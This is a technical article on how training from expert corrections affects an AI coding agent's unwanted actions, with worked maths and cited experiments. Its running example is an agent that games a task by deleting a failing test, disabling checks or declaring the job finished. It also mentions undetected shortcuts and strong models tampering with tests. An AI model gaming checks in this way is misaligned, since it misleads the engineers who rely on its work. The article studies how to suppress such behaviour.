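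Much of what the 4B model learned was to submit a solution. It did so in 52.1% of tasks before training and in more than 97% after cloning, distillation or mixing.

Li and colleagues also measured the reverse KL divergence from the expert in 100 of the learner's own rollouts, which grows when the learner favours actions the expert would almost never take. Under cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 per token, then rose again to 0.126 as training continued. Under mixing, it stayed near 0.10. Training on the expert's labels brought the learner closer to the expert even by a measure that the loss doesn't directly minimise.

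An average over all tokens can hide a rare unwanted action, such as a short command that deletes a test in a rollout that may contain thousands of tokens. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the remaining failures into categories such as wrong solution, wrong file and repetitive loop. No category covered shortcuts like deleting a test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the corrections made such shortcuts rarer.

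## Does imitating a correction suppress the action it replaces?

When the engineer labels a state "repair the function", nothing in the dataset marks deletion as wrong. Several papers conclude that training on such labels does not suppress the learner's bad actions. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) make the strongest statement in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, writing that HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression "do not suppress undesired actions intervened by humans". Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) make the same claim in their review of earlier work in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. Yet the same paper's introduction cites HG-DAgger as an example of methods "penalizing undesired actions step by step".

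Language model researchers tend to make a narrower claim, about the loss. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, call the training signal from expert actions "positive-only", because it includes what the expert did but not how the learner's likely mistake differs. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, write that the log loss has no mechanism for penalising rejected responses.

The loss contains only the expert's action. Lowering it reduces the total probability of all the other actions, but not necessarily the probability of each one, so a particular unwanted action can keep its probability or even gain some. In the simplest case, however, imitating the correction does suppress the action that the learner was most likely to take.

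### Only the expert's action has a weight

Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods showed that DAgger always gives the expert's action a weight of 1. Peng and colleagues write HG-DAgger's loss in nearly the same way, with a weight of 1 on the human's action during a takeover and 0 otherwise.

Developers often record the learner's actions but leave them out of the loss. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) includes a version of HG-DAgger that runs on several robots at once. This version stores every successful rollout in full, with a flag showing who chose each action, but trains only on stretches in which a human chose every action. In *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning clothes-folding robot, the developer reasons that a takeover marks a recent failure, so the weight on the robot's own actions falls gradually to zero over the five seconds before each takeover.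 A weight of zero avoids training the robot to repeat the actions that led to the failure, but doesn't train it to avoid them.

Suppose a test still fails, and the coding agent repairs the function with probability 0.2, deletes the test with probability 0.7 and skips it with probability 0.1. This time it deletes the test. Suppose also that repair earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and the expert deletes the test with probability 0.01. The table shows how each method would train on that state.

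| Method | Action in the loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None, unless the expert also visited the state | None |
| DAgger | Repair | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Delete | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| On-policy distillation | Delete | ln(0.01 / 0.7) = −4.2 |

DAgger trains the policy to imitate the expert's repair rather than the deletion it replaces. Because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to one, training on the repair still affects the probability of the deletion.

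### What one correction does to the other actions

Written in terms of the scores z that go into the softmax, the quantity that DAgger raises is

ln π(a* | s) = z_{a*} − ln Σ_b exp(z_b)

The unwanted action's score appears in the second term, because the sum runs over every action. The derivative of that term with respect to z_b is exp(z_b) divided by the whole sum, which is just π(b | s). A gradient step of size η therefore changes the scores by

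Δz_{a*} = η (1 − π(a* | s))

Δz_b = −η π(b | s) for every other action b

If training can adjust each score separately, the log loss lowers the score of every action except the expert's, in proportion to that action's probability. Hong and colleagues write that the log loss gives "no direct penalty" to the scores of other tokens. This is true only in the sense that the loss has no separate term penalizing those scores, since their gradient isn't zero.

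Here is one step of size 1 for the agent above:

| Action | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair (the correction) | 0.200 | +0.8 | 0.504 |
| Delete | 0.700 | −0.7 | 0.394 |
| Skip | 0.100 | −0.1 | 0.102 |

DAgger does suppress the unwanted action in this case. One correction cuts the probability of deletion from 70% to 39%, even though the engineer never said that deletion was wrong.

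Skipping becomes slightly more likely even though its score fell, because the score for deletion fell by much more. The other actions therefore lose probability in total, but an individual one can gain. The most likely wrong action can't gain, because its score falls at least as much as any other while the score of the expert's action rises. A second step takes the three probabilities to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, and by then the probability of skipping is falling too.

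The downward push also doesn't depend on a negative weight. In the reinforcement-learning version of this example, the average reward equals the probability of repair. The gradient of that probability is DAgger's gradient multiplied by π(repair), which is 0.2. With the same step size, reinforcement learning therefore lowers the score for deletion by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.7 for DAgger. Reinforcement learning trains on the deletions the learner samples, but the learner must also sample the repair by chance, whereas in DAgger the engineer supplies it. Chen and Yuille prove a related result for a pairwise loss. At the start of training, if the rejected actions are sampled from the learner, this loss pushes the scores in the same direction as imitation does.

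This result favours DAgger specifically when the learner often takes the unwanted action and the expert labels the state in which it does so. The expert provides that label under the original protocol, but not when they take over after the deletion, as in the previous section's coding example.

### The last one per cent

Because the push on an unwanted action is proportional to its probability, it weakens as training succeeds. With only two actions, the rate is easy to work out. Let p be the probability of the unwanted one. A step of size 1 raises the score of the wanted action by p and lowers the other by p, so the gap between them grows by 2p. The odds in favour of the wanted action, roughly 1/p when p is small, are multiplied by e^(2p), or about 1 + 2p. They therefore grow by about 2 with every step, and after t steps

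p ≈ 1 / (2t)

An agent that initially deletes half the time does so 4.6% of the time after 10 steps, 0.5% after 100 and 0.05% after 1,000. Reducing the rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about 450 steps, and reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 4,500 more.

The exact figures depend on the step size, and many neural network optimisers rescale their steps in ways that can speed up the end of training. But further training on the label alone would reduce the loss very little. At p = 0.001 the loss is 0.001, so removing the remaining deletions would lower it by no more than that. A developer watching the loss curve would probably have stopped already.

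### When actions share features

A neural network computes the scores for all actions from the same parameters, so changing them to favour repair can also favour similar actions.

The smallest example needs two features. Suppose the agent is still investigating a bug, and will read another file with probability 0.8, repair the faulty function with probability 0.1, or delete the test with probability 0.1. The first feature is 1 if the action changes any file, and the second is 1 if it changes the faulty function; otherwise, each is 0. Repair then has features (1, 1), deletion (1, 0) and reading (0, 0). Each action's score is a weighted sum of its features.

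The gradient for the two weights is the features of the expert's action minus the average features under the current policy:

(1, 1) − (0.2, 0.1) = (0.8, 0.9)

A step of size 1 adds 0.8 to the first weight and 0.9 to the second. This raises the score for repair by 1.7 and the score for deletion by 0.8, and leaves the score for reading unchanged. The probability of repair rises from 0.10 to 0.35, reading falls from 0.80 to 0.51, and deletion *rises* from 0.10 to 0.14. Deletion rises because the correction has taught the agent to change something instead of reading, and deleting a test also changes something.

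With more steps on the same label, the probability of deletion goes to 0.13, then 0.10, then 0.09. The increase is temporary because training eventually uses the second feature, which distinguishes repair from deletion. Without such a feature, both probabilities would rise together until each reached one half. A real network can almost certainly tell a repair from a deletion, but fine-tuning often lasts only a few passes over the data and may stop while the probability of deletion is still above its starting value.

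Unlike in the previous example, deletion was unlikely at first. It gained probability from reading, which began as by far the most likely wrong action. Shared features are therefore most dangerous for unwanted actions that the learner still rarely takes.

### Rejected answers that grew more likely

Hong and colleagues observed this kind of increase in a language model. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people marked one of two responses as better. The log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rose together throughout training, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the preferred ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model was learning the general style of a dialogue, which good and bad responses share.

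*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports the same result for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on correct solutions also raised the log probabilities of incorrect ones, and the two sets of log probabilities stayed close. Adding the incorrect solutions to the loss as negative examples lowered their probability, while the probability of the correct solutions rose.

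Later work gives a less clear picture. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on code, using three models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on 2,500 examples and, every 100 updates, measured the average log probability of preferred programs, rejected programs and variants of both for 500 of those examples. They report that fine-tuning on the preferred programs steadily raised the probability of those programs and so lowered that of all other responses, since the probabilities must sum to one. But the sum only requires the others to fall in total, so it doesn't explain why each of them should fall, as the skipping example shows.

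*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training on one example changes a network's other predictions, describes confidence curves that change direction during fine-tuning, at different points for different types of response. A rise followed by a fall, as in the two-feature example, would produce such a curve. If that is what happens, whether a study finds that rejected answers gain or lose probability may depend partly on how long the model was trained.

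The starting model probably also matters. OPT-350M had a lot to learn about dialogue in general, while the models that Yin and colleagues used were already specialised in code. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model had already been trained as a chatbot.

These experiments measured the probability of particular strings, so they don't show that fine-tuning on good answers makes bad answers more common. Any one string of a few hundred tokens is extremely unlikely. If a model narrows its output from every kind of text to plausible solutions of a mathematics problem, a particular wrong solution may become a thousand times more likely while the total probability of wrong solutions falls. For the coding agent, what matters is the combined probability of all the commands that would delete the test, which can fall even when the probability of one rejected command rises.

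The experiments also trained on fixed sets of preferred answers, whereas in DAgger the learner acts again after each round. If it has started deleting tests more often, the engineer will label more of the states that follow a deletion. The results are enough to reject the idea that imitation always lowers the probability of a rejected answer, but they are weak evidence about what happens to an action that the learner keeps taking and the expert keeps correcting.

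### Continuous actions

A steering angle is a continuous value, not a choice from a list, so the effect of a correction depends on where the unwanted angle lies. Suppose there is a tree straight ahead and a ditch on the right. The learner steers 10 degrees right, into the ditch, and the expert corrects this to 10 degrees left. Training with squared error moves the learner's prediction towards the expert's angle. This makes the ditch less likely at once, but halfway through the move the prediction is zero degrees, which steers into the tree. An unwanted angle between the learner's choice and the expert's therefore becomes more likely before it becomes less likely. Averaging a correction to the left with one to the right also moves the prediction towards the tree, as in the earlier example.

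A policy that fits the expert's correction perfectly can still take the unwanted action. Suppose the policy picks steering angles from a bell curve centred on the expert's 10 degrees left, with a fixed standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the car hits the tree at anything less than 6 degrees left, it will hit the tree 2.3% of the time. More training on the same correction can't change this, since the curve's centre already matches the expert's angle. The developer has to make the curve narrower or have the car always steer at the angle at its centre.

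Many newer robot policies use other losses. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced PHIL, allows for log loss, diffusion and flow matching. A diffusion policy learns to remove random noise added to the expert's action during training. Flow matching is similar, but the network learns which way to move from noise towards an action. If an expert passes the tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time, both kinds of policy can represent the two routes without steering into the tree.

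Neither loss has a term for the unwanted action, so both suppress it only indirectly. With a lot of noise, the training samples are spread over all possible angles, and the network learns to move them towards the expert's angle. With little noise, the samples all lie close to the expert's angle, so the network gets almost no training on what to do with a nearly finished action that points at the tree. It avoids the tree only if the early steps have already moved the action away. This usually works when the network has learned the early steps well, but a mistake there leaves the action in a region where the corrections have barely trained the network.

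### States without a correction

So far, the correction and the unwanted action have occurred in the same state. An agent working in new repositories will mostly encounter states that nobody has labelled, and its behavior there depends on how far each correction generalizes.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with language models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for this from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. After a small step on label y in state x, the change in the log probabilities in another state x′ is approximately

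Δ ln π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the gradient with respect to the scores in the labelled state, which equals the current probabilities with 1 subtracted from the label's probability. K measures how strongly the scores in the two states depend on the same parameters. A turns changes in scores into changes in log probability, so that the probabilities in x′ still sum to one.

Suppose the agent's probabilities in both states are those from the first example, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and K transfers a fifth of each change in score to the other state. The correction that lowered the probability of deletion from 0.70 to 0.39 in the labelled state lowers it only to 0.65 in the other. If K is zero, the other state's probabilities don't change. K can also transfer a change from one action to a different one, as the shared feature did, so a correction in one state can make an unwanted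 action more likely in another.

DAgger's extra labels cover only states that come up during training. An agent corrected only on failing tests may later face a failing style check and disable the check instead of fixing the code. The corrections about tests will help only to the extent that the network treats the two situations alike.

Cai and colleagues identify a related problem with learning from takeovers. A robot that makes a mistake at one step tends to repeat it over the next few, and because HG-DAgger trains only on the states where the human intervened, the human has to give much the same correction repeatedly. Intervening early keeps the robot out of danger but makes this worse in one respect, because the dataset then consists mainly of safe states, which make it hard to learn what to do in a dangerous one. Cai and colleagues' method also applies each correction to predicted future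 states.

A learner can also imitate corrections where none are needed, which creates an unwanted action it may not have had before. Jiang and colleagues warn that when a human intervenes only after an error, much of the correction shows the robot how to recover. As the share of such data grows, the robot more often makes recovery movements when there is nothing to recover from. In their experiments, policies trained on corrections that began before the expected error made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements. A coding agent trained on many examples of "undo the edit" could similarly start undoing good edits.

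### If the learner fits the corrections exactly

If the learner gives the expert's action a probability of 1 in every state, all other actions have a probability of 0, even though the loss has no explicit term for removing them. Yin and colleagues state as a theorem that as the log loss goes to 0, the probability of the preferred answer goes to 1 and that of the rejected answer goes to 0.

A version of this holds for imperfect learners. If the loss in a state is L, the expert's action has probability e^(−L), so all the other actions together have probability 1 − e^(−L), which is never more than L. With a loss of 0.01, all unwanted actions combined have at most a 1% probability, whatever features they share. This bound guarantees suppression, so anyone who claims that imitation cannot suppress unwanted actions has to explain why it doesn't apply.

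One reason is that the training loss is an average over the whole dataset. Suppose that in 1% of the states, a test is failing and deleting it is tempting. In each of these states, the agent has a 63% chance of deleting the test, which gives a loss of about 1. If it behaves perfectly everywhere else, the average loss is only about 0.01.

Experts also aren't fully predictable. If the engineer might write the same repair in ten equally likely ways, even a perfect learner has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. A learner that spreads 90% of its probability evenly over those ten repairs and gives the other 10% to deletion has a loss of 2.41. To tell the two learners apart from the loss alone, the developer would have to know that the minimum is 2.30, which nobody can calculate for a human engineer. As with the obsolete tests, the best-fitting learner also copies any deletions the engineer makes.

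The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss and that the network can represent the expert's policy. Both assumptions are doubtful in the cases where people most want corrections. When the network is too simple to match the expert in every state, some loss remains, and where it remains depends on how common each state is, not on how harmful a mistake there would be.

So the objection refutes the claim that positive examples can never suppress an action. It gives much less assurance about an actual agent, where the relevant probability is small, unknown and obscured by averaging.

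### What a small remainder can do

Suppose training leaves the agent with a probability of 0.001 of taking an unwanted action at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

Ten tasks of 100 turns each come to only 1,000 turns. To bring the chance of at least one unwanted action in those turns down to 1%, the probability per turn would have to be about 0.00001. Under the 1/(2t) rule, the probability reaches 0.001 after about 500 training steps on that state and 0.00001 after about 50,000.

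Whether this matters depends on whether the action can be undone. Deleting a test in one of every ten tasks is a nuisance if the engineer can restore it, but a 63% chance of an irreversible command is a disaster.

A developer can also reduce the remaining probability of the unwanted action when the agent runs, without further training. Li and colleagues collected their training rollouts at a *temperature* of 0.7, which means dividing every score by 0.7 before applying the softmax. For a choice between two tokens, this lowers a probability of 0.001 to about 0.00005, and the chance of at least one occurrence in 1,000 steps from 63% to 5%. They also used *top-p* sampling with a limit of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If the right token had a probability of 0.999, a token with a probability of 0.001 would never be sampled.

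They evaluated with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks its most likely token. The learner in the 2011 version of DAgger was deterministic too. Such a policy takes the wanted action whenever it scores higher than the others. In the first example, a single correction was enough, because repairing the function then scored 0.50 and deleting the test 0.39, so a greedy agent that chose between whole actions would make the repair every time. But if the corrections had lowered deletion only from 0.70 to 0.51, the same agent would still delete the test every time.

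## Penalising unwanted actions through costs, rewards and reverse KL

Imitating a correction makes an unwanted action less likely only by making another action more likely. Other methods score the learner's own actions, using a measure such as a cost, a reward or the expert's probability of taking the action, and train the learner to avoid those that score badly. These methods differ mainly in where the score comes from, and so in what the expert must supply.

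### The cost of each action

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car on a cliff road. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate, so a policy that drives off the cliff immediately can agree with the expert at almost every step.

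Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on the costs that define recoverability: Q*(s, a) is the expected cost if the learner takes action a and the expert then takes over. Each rollout provides one estimate of this cost:

1. The learner acts until a randomly chosen step.
2. At that step the software tries an action, which may also be random.
3. The expert finishes the rollout, and the software records the cost from that step on.

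AggreVaTe adds these records to its dataset in rounds, as DAgger does with labels. The loss in round i is

ℓ_i(π) = E_{s ~ d_π_i} [ Σ_a π(a | s) Q*(s, a) ]

One simple way to train a policy is to fit a model that predicts the cost of each action, and have the policy choose the action with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose the coding agent has made a clumsy edit, the test still fails, and there is no backup of the test file. The engineer would undo the edit. Rereading the function first would add one turn, while deleting the test would add 20, because she would have to reconstruct it.

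*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) adapts the method to neural networks. One of its updates multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−η Q*(s, a)) and rescales the results to sum to one. The table compares this update, with η = 0.1, with a DAgger step of size 1.

| Action | Extra cost | Probability before | After DAgger step | After cost update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
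| Undo the edit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Reread the function | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Delete the test | 20 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

DAgger lowers the probabilities of rereading and deletion equally. The cost update nearly eliminates deletion but makes rereading more likely, because rereading is almost as good as the engineer's choice. After five cost updates, the probability of deletion is about 0.00004.

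This update doesn't weaken as deletion becomes rare, because the multiplier depends only on the cost. Ordinary gradient descent on the scores behaves differently:

Δz_b = −η π(b | s) ( Q*(s, b) − Q̄ )

where Q̄ is the policy's average cost in that state. The push is again proportional to the action's probability, so it fades as it does in DAgger. But it is also proportional to the extra cost. With only repair and deletion to choose from, a rare deletion that costs 20 extra turns gets about 20 times DAgger's push at the same step size.

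The guarantee changes in the same way. With enough rounds, AggreVaTe's excess cost is at most T times the best available policy's average extra cost per step on the training states. If that policy rereads unnecessarily on 10% of 100 turns and never deletes a test, the bound is 10 turns. DAgger's bound for the same policy is uTε = 20 × 100 × 0.1 = 200 turns, because u stays at 20 even if the policy never deletes a test.

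AggreVaTe's drawback is that it takes more work, because a rollout of 100 turns gives it only one cost, while DAgger gets 100 labels. To measure the cost of deleting a test, the software also has to delete one and leave the engineer to clean up, unless she can estimate the cost herself. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then using AggreVaTe to refine the result. The cost must also include the harm done by the unwanted action. If it counts only failing tests, deleting a failing test will be a low-cost way to finish the task.

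A less obvious problem is that Q* assumes the expert acts from then on. If the engineer can restore the test from version control in two turns, deleting it has an extra cost of only 2. An agent that deletes the test and then declares the job finished does much more damage. Ross and Bagnell give a similar example in which an expert can drive safely along a narrow cliff road, but every policy available to the learner would fall off. AggreVaTe still favours that road over a longer, safer one, because it calculates costs as if the expert were driving.

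Ross and Bagnell report no experiments. Sun and colleagues tested their version on simulated robots and on a task of parsing sentences from images. They report that it matched the expert, and outperformed it when the expert was suboptimal, which is possible because Q* can rank another action above the expert's choice. The recent coding-agent experiments by Li and colleagues include an "AggreVaTe-style" variant, but it borrows only the switch from learner to expert and uses no costs.

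### Inferring bad actions from takeovers

A person who can't put a cost on an action may still know when to take control. *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), uses that decision as evidence about the learner's actions. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), gives each action a score Q(s, a), where lower is better, and the policy takes the action with the lowest score. The loss has three parts:

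- For the learner's actions when no takeover is near, max(0, Q(s, a) − B), which keeps "good enough" actions below a threshold B.
- For its last few actions before a takeover, max(0, B − Q(s, a)), which moves "bad" actions above the threshold.
- For the expert's action a* during a takeover, the sum of max(0, Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a′)) over the other actions a′, which makes the expert's action score best.

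The second part penalises the unwanted action directly. It raises the action's score at a constant rate until the score reaches B. The policy then avoids that action as long as some alternative scores below B.

The developer has to decide how many actions before a takeover to penalise. If the engineer takes over just after the agent deletes a test, penalising the last two actions covers the deletion and the clumsy edit before it. Penalising a third would include reading the function, which was sensible.

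Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to turn a sharp corner without hitting anything, choosing among 64 short manoeuvres. They treated the 15 steps before each takeover as mistakes. When trained by cloning, the car still collided after 1,680 samples, all from the expert.

| Method | Expert samples before collisions stopped | Total samples | Jerkiness after training |
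|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | | | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner than EIL but kept weaving, because its data consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries. EIL drove more smoothly because it also learned from the stretches where the expert did not intervene. In simulation, EIL needed less data than HG-DAgger, so the evidence on which learns faster is mixed. The evidence that EIL reduces unnecessary recovery movements is better, though it comes from one corner and a small car.

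### Takeovers as negative rewards

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) does without a fixed number of actions to blame. It gives the action immediately before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other action a reward of 0. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then estimates the value of each action,

Q(s, a) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

where r_0 is the reward for the action itself, r_1 the reward for the next one, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Training moves the policy towards actions with higher values.

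With γ = 0.9, a takeover just after the deletion adds −1 to the value of the deletion, −0.9 to that of the clumsy edit, and −0.81 to that of reading the function. But if only three in ten rollouts that begin with reading end this way, and the rest need no takeover, the value of reading averages about −0.24. Given enough rollouts, most of the penalty therefore goes to the actions that reliably lead to takeovers.

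The expert doesn't have to demonstrate a good action. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Imitating her would teach the car to brake hard, while penalising the actions before the takeover teaches it to avoid getting that close. (*Intervention Weighted Regression*'s original paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), also treats takeovers as an implicit reward, but uses them to weight the actions it imitates.)

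Luo and colleagues compared methods on simulated robots, using programs of varying skill as experts. These are the results for a two-legged walker, and a score of 100 is the reference for a good policy.

| Expert's approximate score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 112.7 |
| 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 | 69.7 |
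| 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 19.7 |

With the weakest expert, RLIF reached 102.9 when takeovers followed mistakes but only 19.1 when they were random, so the timing clearly carried the useful information. However, a separate value function determined the timing, not the weak expert. It usually triggered a takeover when its estimate for the expert's action exceeded its estimate for the learner's by some margin, and it could come from a much better policy. The experiment therefore combines a weak expert's actions with well-chosen times to intervene. RLIF did worse when Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate.

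RLIF also worked on a real robot arm with a human operator. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in about 20 minutes, with a 100% success rate, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. People can evidently time takeovers well enough for such tasks.

A coding agent's mistakes can be harder to see. If the engineer checks only whether the test suite passes, she may miss the deletion, which would then get a reward of 0, the highest available. Because RLIF penalises actions that prompt a takeover, it can also favour unwanted actions that are hard to detect.

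### High and low values for competing actions

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), a 2023 method, uses the two actions available during a takeover: the one the human takes and the one the learner would have taken. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the human's action a_h a value of +1 and the learner's overridden action a_n a value of −1. Higher is better here, and the loss is

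( Q(s, a_h) − 1 )² + ( Q(s, a_n) + 1 )² + ( Q(s, a) − γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) )²

The first two terms apply only during takeovers. The third applies to every recorded action a, where s′ is the next state. This term passes values back to earlier actions, including those the learner took without interference.

Peng and colleagues first considered a reward of +1 for the human's actions and −1 for the actions the human overrode. They could not use the −1 because the overridden actions were never executed, so the next state needed to calculate their value was unknown. With only the +1, the learner could collect more reward by behaving badly, because the human then stayed in control.

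Suppose the agent has deleted a test and is about to finish when the engineer takes over and restores it. PVP gives "restore the test" a value of +1 and the rejected action, "finish", a value of −1. To do this, the software must record what the agent was about to do, which an ordinary takeover leaves out.

The deletion itself has no label, because it came before the takeover, and the third term moves its value towards γ times the best value in the next state. The best action in that state is the engineer's, which has a value of +1. With γ = 0.99, the deletion therefore gets a value of about 0.99, almost as high as that of a correct action.

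This matters less in driving. When a car is heading off the road, the policy usually keeps proposing much the same steering after the human takes over, so the −1 labels fall on similar actions in similar states. But a deletion happens once, and PVP labels it −1 only if the engineer blocks it before it runs.

Peng and colleagues tested PVP with people driving a simulated car through heavy traffic. Each method trained for 40,000 to 51,000 steps, and the car then drove alone on new roads.

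| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 4.5% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 35,800 | 46.5% |
| PVP without the third term | 13,500 | 22.0% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 85.7% |

PVP did far better with less than half the human control. But the version without the third term still had the −1 labels and did worse than Intervention Weighted Regression, which has no negative signal, so the labels alone don't explain the improvement. The main ablations don't include a version that removes only the −1 labels, and most of the comparison methods were run only once.

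In 2025, Cai and colleagues objected that PVP and similar methods still require a person to watch constantly and anticipate failures. Their software shows the person the robot's predicted path, then turns each takeover into preference pairs for the predicted states. The 2026 clothes-folding robot uses no negative weights.

### Reverse KL and on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation penalises unwanted actions using the probabilities of a stronger model, the expert. The learner writes its own turns, and the expert computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Training then lowers the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_e), which is the average of ln( π(a | s) / π_e(a | s) ) over the learner's actions, where π is the learner's policy and π_e is the expert's.

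To find the direction of the update, take the derivative with respect to the score z_b. Changing the score alters both the probabilities and the logarithms. The changes in the logarithms, weighted by the learner's probabilities, add up to the change in total probability, which is zero. Only the changes in the probabilities outside the logarithm matter, and the softmax derivative then gives

Δz_b = −η π(b | s) [ ln( π(b | s) / π_e(b | s) ) − KL(π ‖ π_e) ]

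In practice, the software doesn't add up every possible action. It samples an action a from the learner and multiplies the gradient of ln π(a | s) by

w = −ln( π(a | s) / π_e(a | s) )

The average of these updates equals the exact update, because subtracting a constant from every weight does not change that average. The weight is negative whenever the learner is more likely than the expert to take the sampled action.

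Here is the average effect of one step of size 1 on the agent that deletes a failing test 70% of the time.

| Action | Learner before | Expert | Weight if sampled | Average change in score | Learner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.20 | 0.98 | +1.6 | +0.90 | 0.57 |
| Delete | 0.70 | 0.01 | −4.2 | −0.95 | 0.31 |
| Skip | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.3 | +0.06 | 0.12 |

Deletion falls to 0.31, compared with 0.39 after one DAgger step. Skipping rises slightly despite its negative weight, because the learner samples deletion much more often and each penalty for deletion raises the scores of the other actions.

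A weight of −4.2 can make the advantage over DAgger look larger than it is. If there are only two actions, and the learner deletes with a small probability p and the expert with a much smaller probability q, the push against deletion is about ln(p/q) times DAgger's. For p = 0.001 and q = 0.000001, the push is 6.9 times as strong, but it still shrinks as p falls. The learner also has to sample the deletion before training can penalise it directly, which at p = 0.001 happens about once in 1,000 visits to the state.

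Training stops making deletion less likely once the learner deletes as often as the expert. If the learner deletes less often, the weight becomes positive and training makes deletion more likely. This matters in practice because ImpossibleBench showed that strong models also tamper with tests.

For language models, the penalty applies token by token. The first token that commits the agent to deleting a test may be very unlikely under the expert, so it gets a large negative weight. Once that token is in the text, the rest of the command may be predictable, so the remaining tokens get weights near zero. Distillation can therefore penalise the point where the agent went wrong without anyone finding it first.

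Distillation needs the expert's probabilities, and it also needs early rollouts that get far enough to be worth scoring, but weak learners often can't produce them. In the 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues, learners trained with distillation solved slightly fewer coding tasks than those trained with DAgger, which uses only positive weights. The experiments didn't measure which method was better at removing shortcuts.

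### Information required and suppression obtained

Suppose again that the engineer takes over one turn after the agent deletes a test. AggreVaTe and distillation don't use takeovers, so for their entries in the table, suppose that the software has collected the data they need for the state before the deletion.

| Method | Information required | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AggreVaTe | Cost of the deletion if the engineer then finishes the task | A penalty that grows with the cost, but is small if she can easily restore the test |
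| EIL | When she took over, and how many earlier actions to blame | Moves its score past a threshold, along with any other action in that window |
| RLIF | When she took over | A reward of −1, with some of the blame passed to earlier actions |
| PVP | Her actions and those the agent would have taken during the takeover | No direct penalty; "finish" gets the −1 instead |
| On-policy distillation | The expert's probability for each token | A negative weight while the agent is likelier than the expert to delete |

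A takeover time is the easiest of these for a person to provide, but the software must then infer which action was wrong. Costs and token probabilities identify the action more precisely, but a human engineer can rarely supply them. She could more easily find the deletion in the log and write down what the agent should have done instead. PVP's first two terms could use that pair of actions, but PVP usually collects such pairs only while she is in control.

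## Training on corrections as preference pairs

When an engineer reads the agent's log and writes down what it should have done, DAgger trains only on her correction. Keeping the agent's original action as well requires no extra work from her and gives a preference pair (s, a⁺, a⁻), where a⁺ is the correction and a⁻ is the agent's action in the same state s.

In the coding example, the agent deletes a failing test and the engineer labels the state "undo the edit". This gives a pair in which "undo the edit" is preferred to "delete the test". One turn later, the agent finishes and she writes "restore the test", which gives a second pair in which "restore the test" is preferred to "finish". States where she agrees with the agent yield no pair.

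The pair is valid only if the expert objected to a⁻ and both actions are for the same state. An ordinary takeover one turn after the deletion therefore gives no pair for the deletion, because the expert is acting in a later state.

### From a preference to a loss

DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, turns such pairs into a loss for the policy. Suppose each action has an unknown reward r(s, a), and the aim is a policy with a high average reward that stays close to a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the learner before preference training. In each state, training should then maximise

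Σ_a π(a | s) r(s, a) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. (It has nothing to do with the β_i in DAgger's mixture.) Now define another policy,

π̂(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( r(s, a) / β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective leaves β ln Z(s) − β KL(π ‖ π̂). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π̂. At the best policy, therefore,

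r(s, a) = β ln( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + β ln Z(s)

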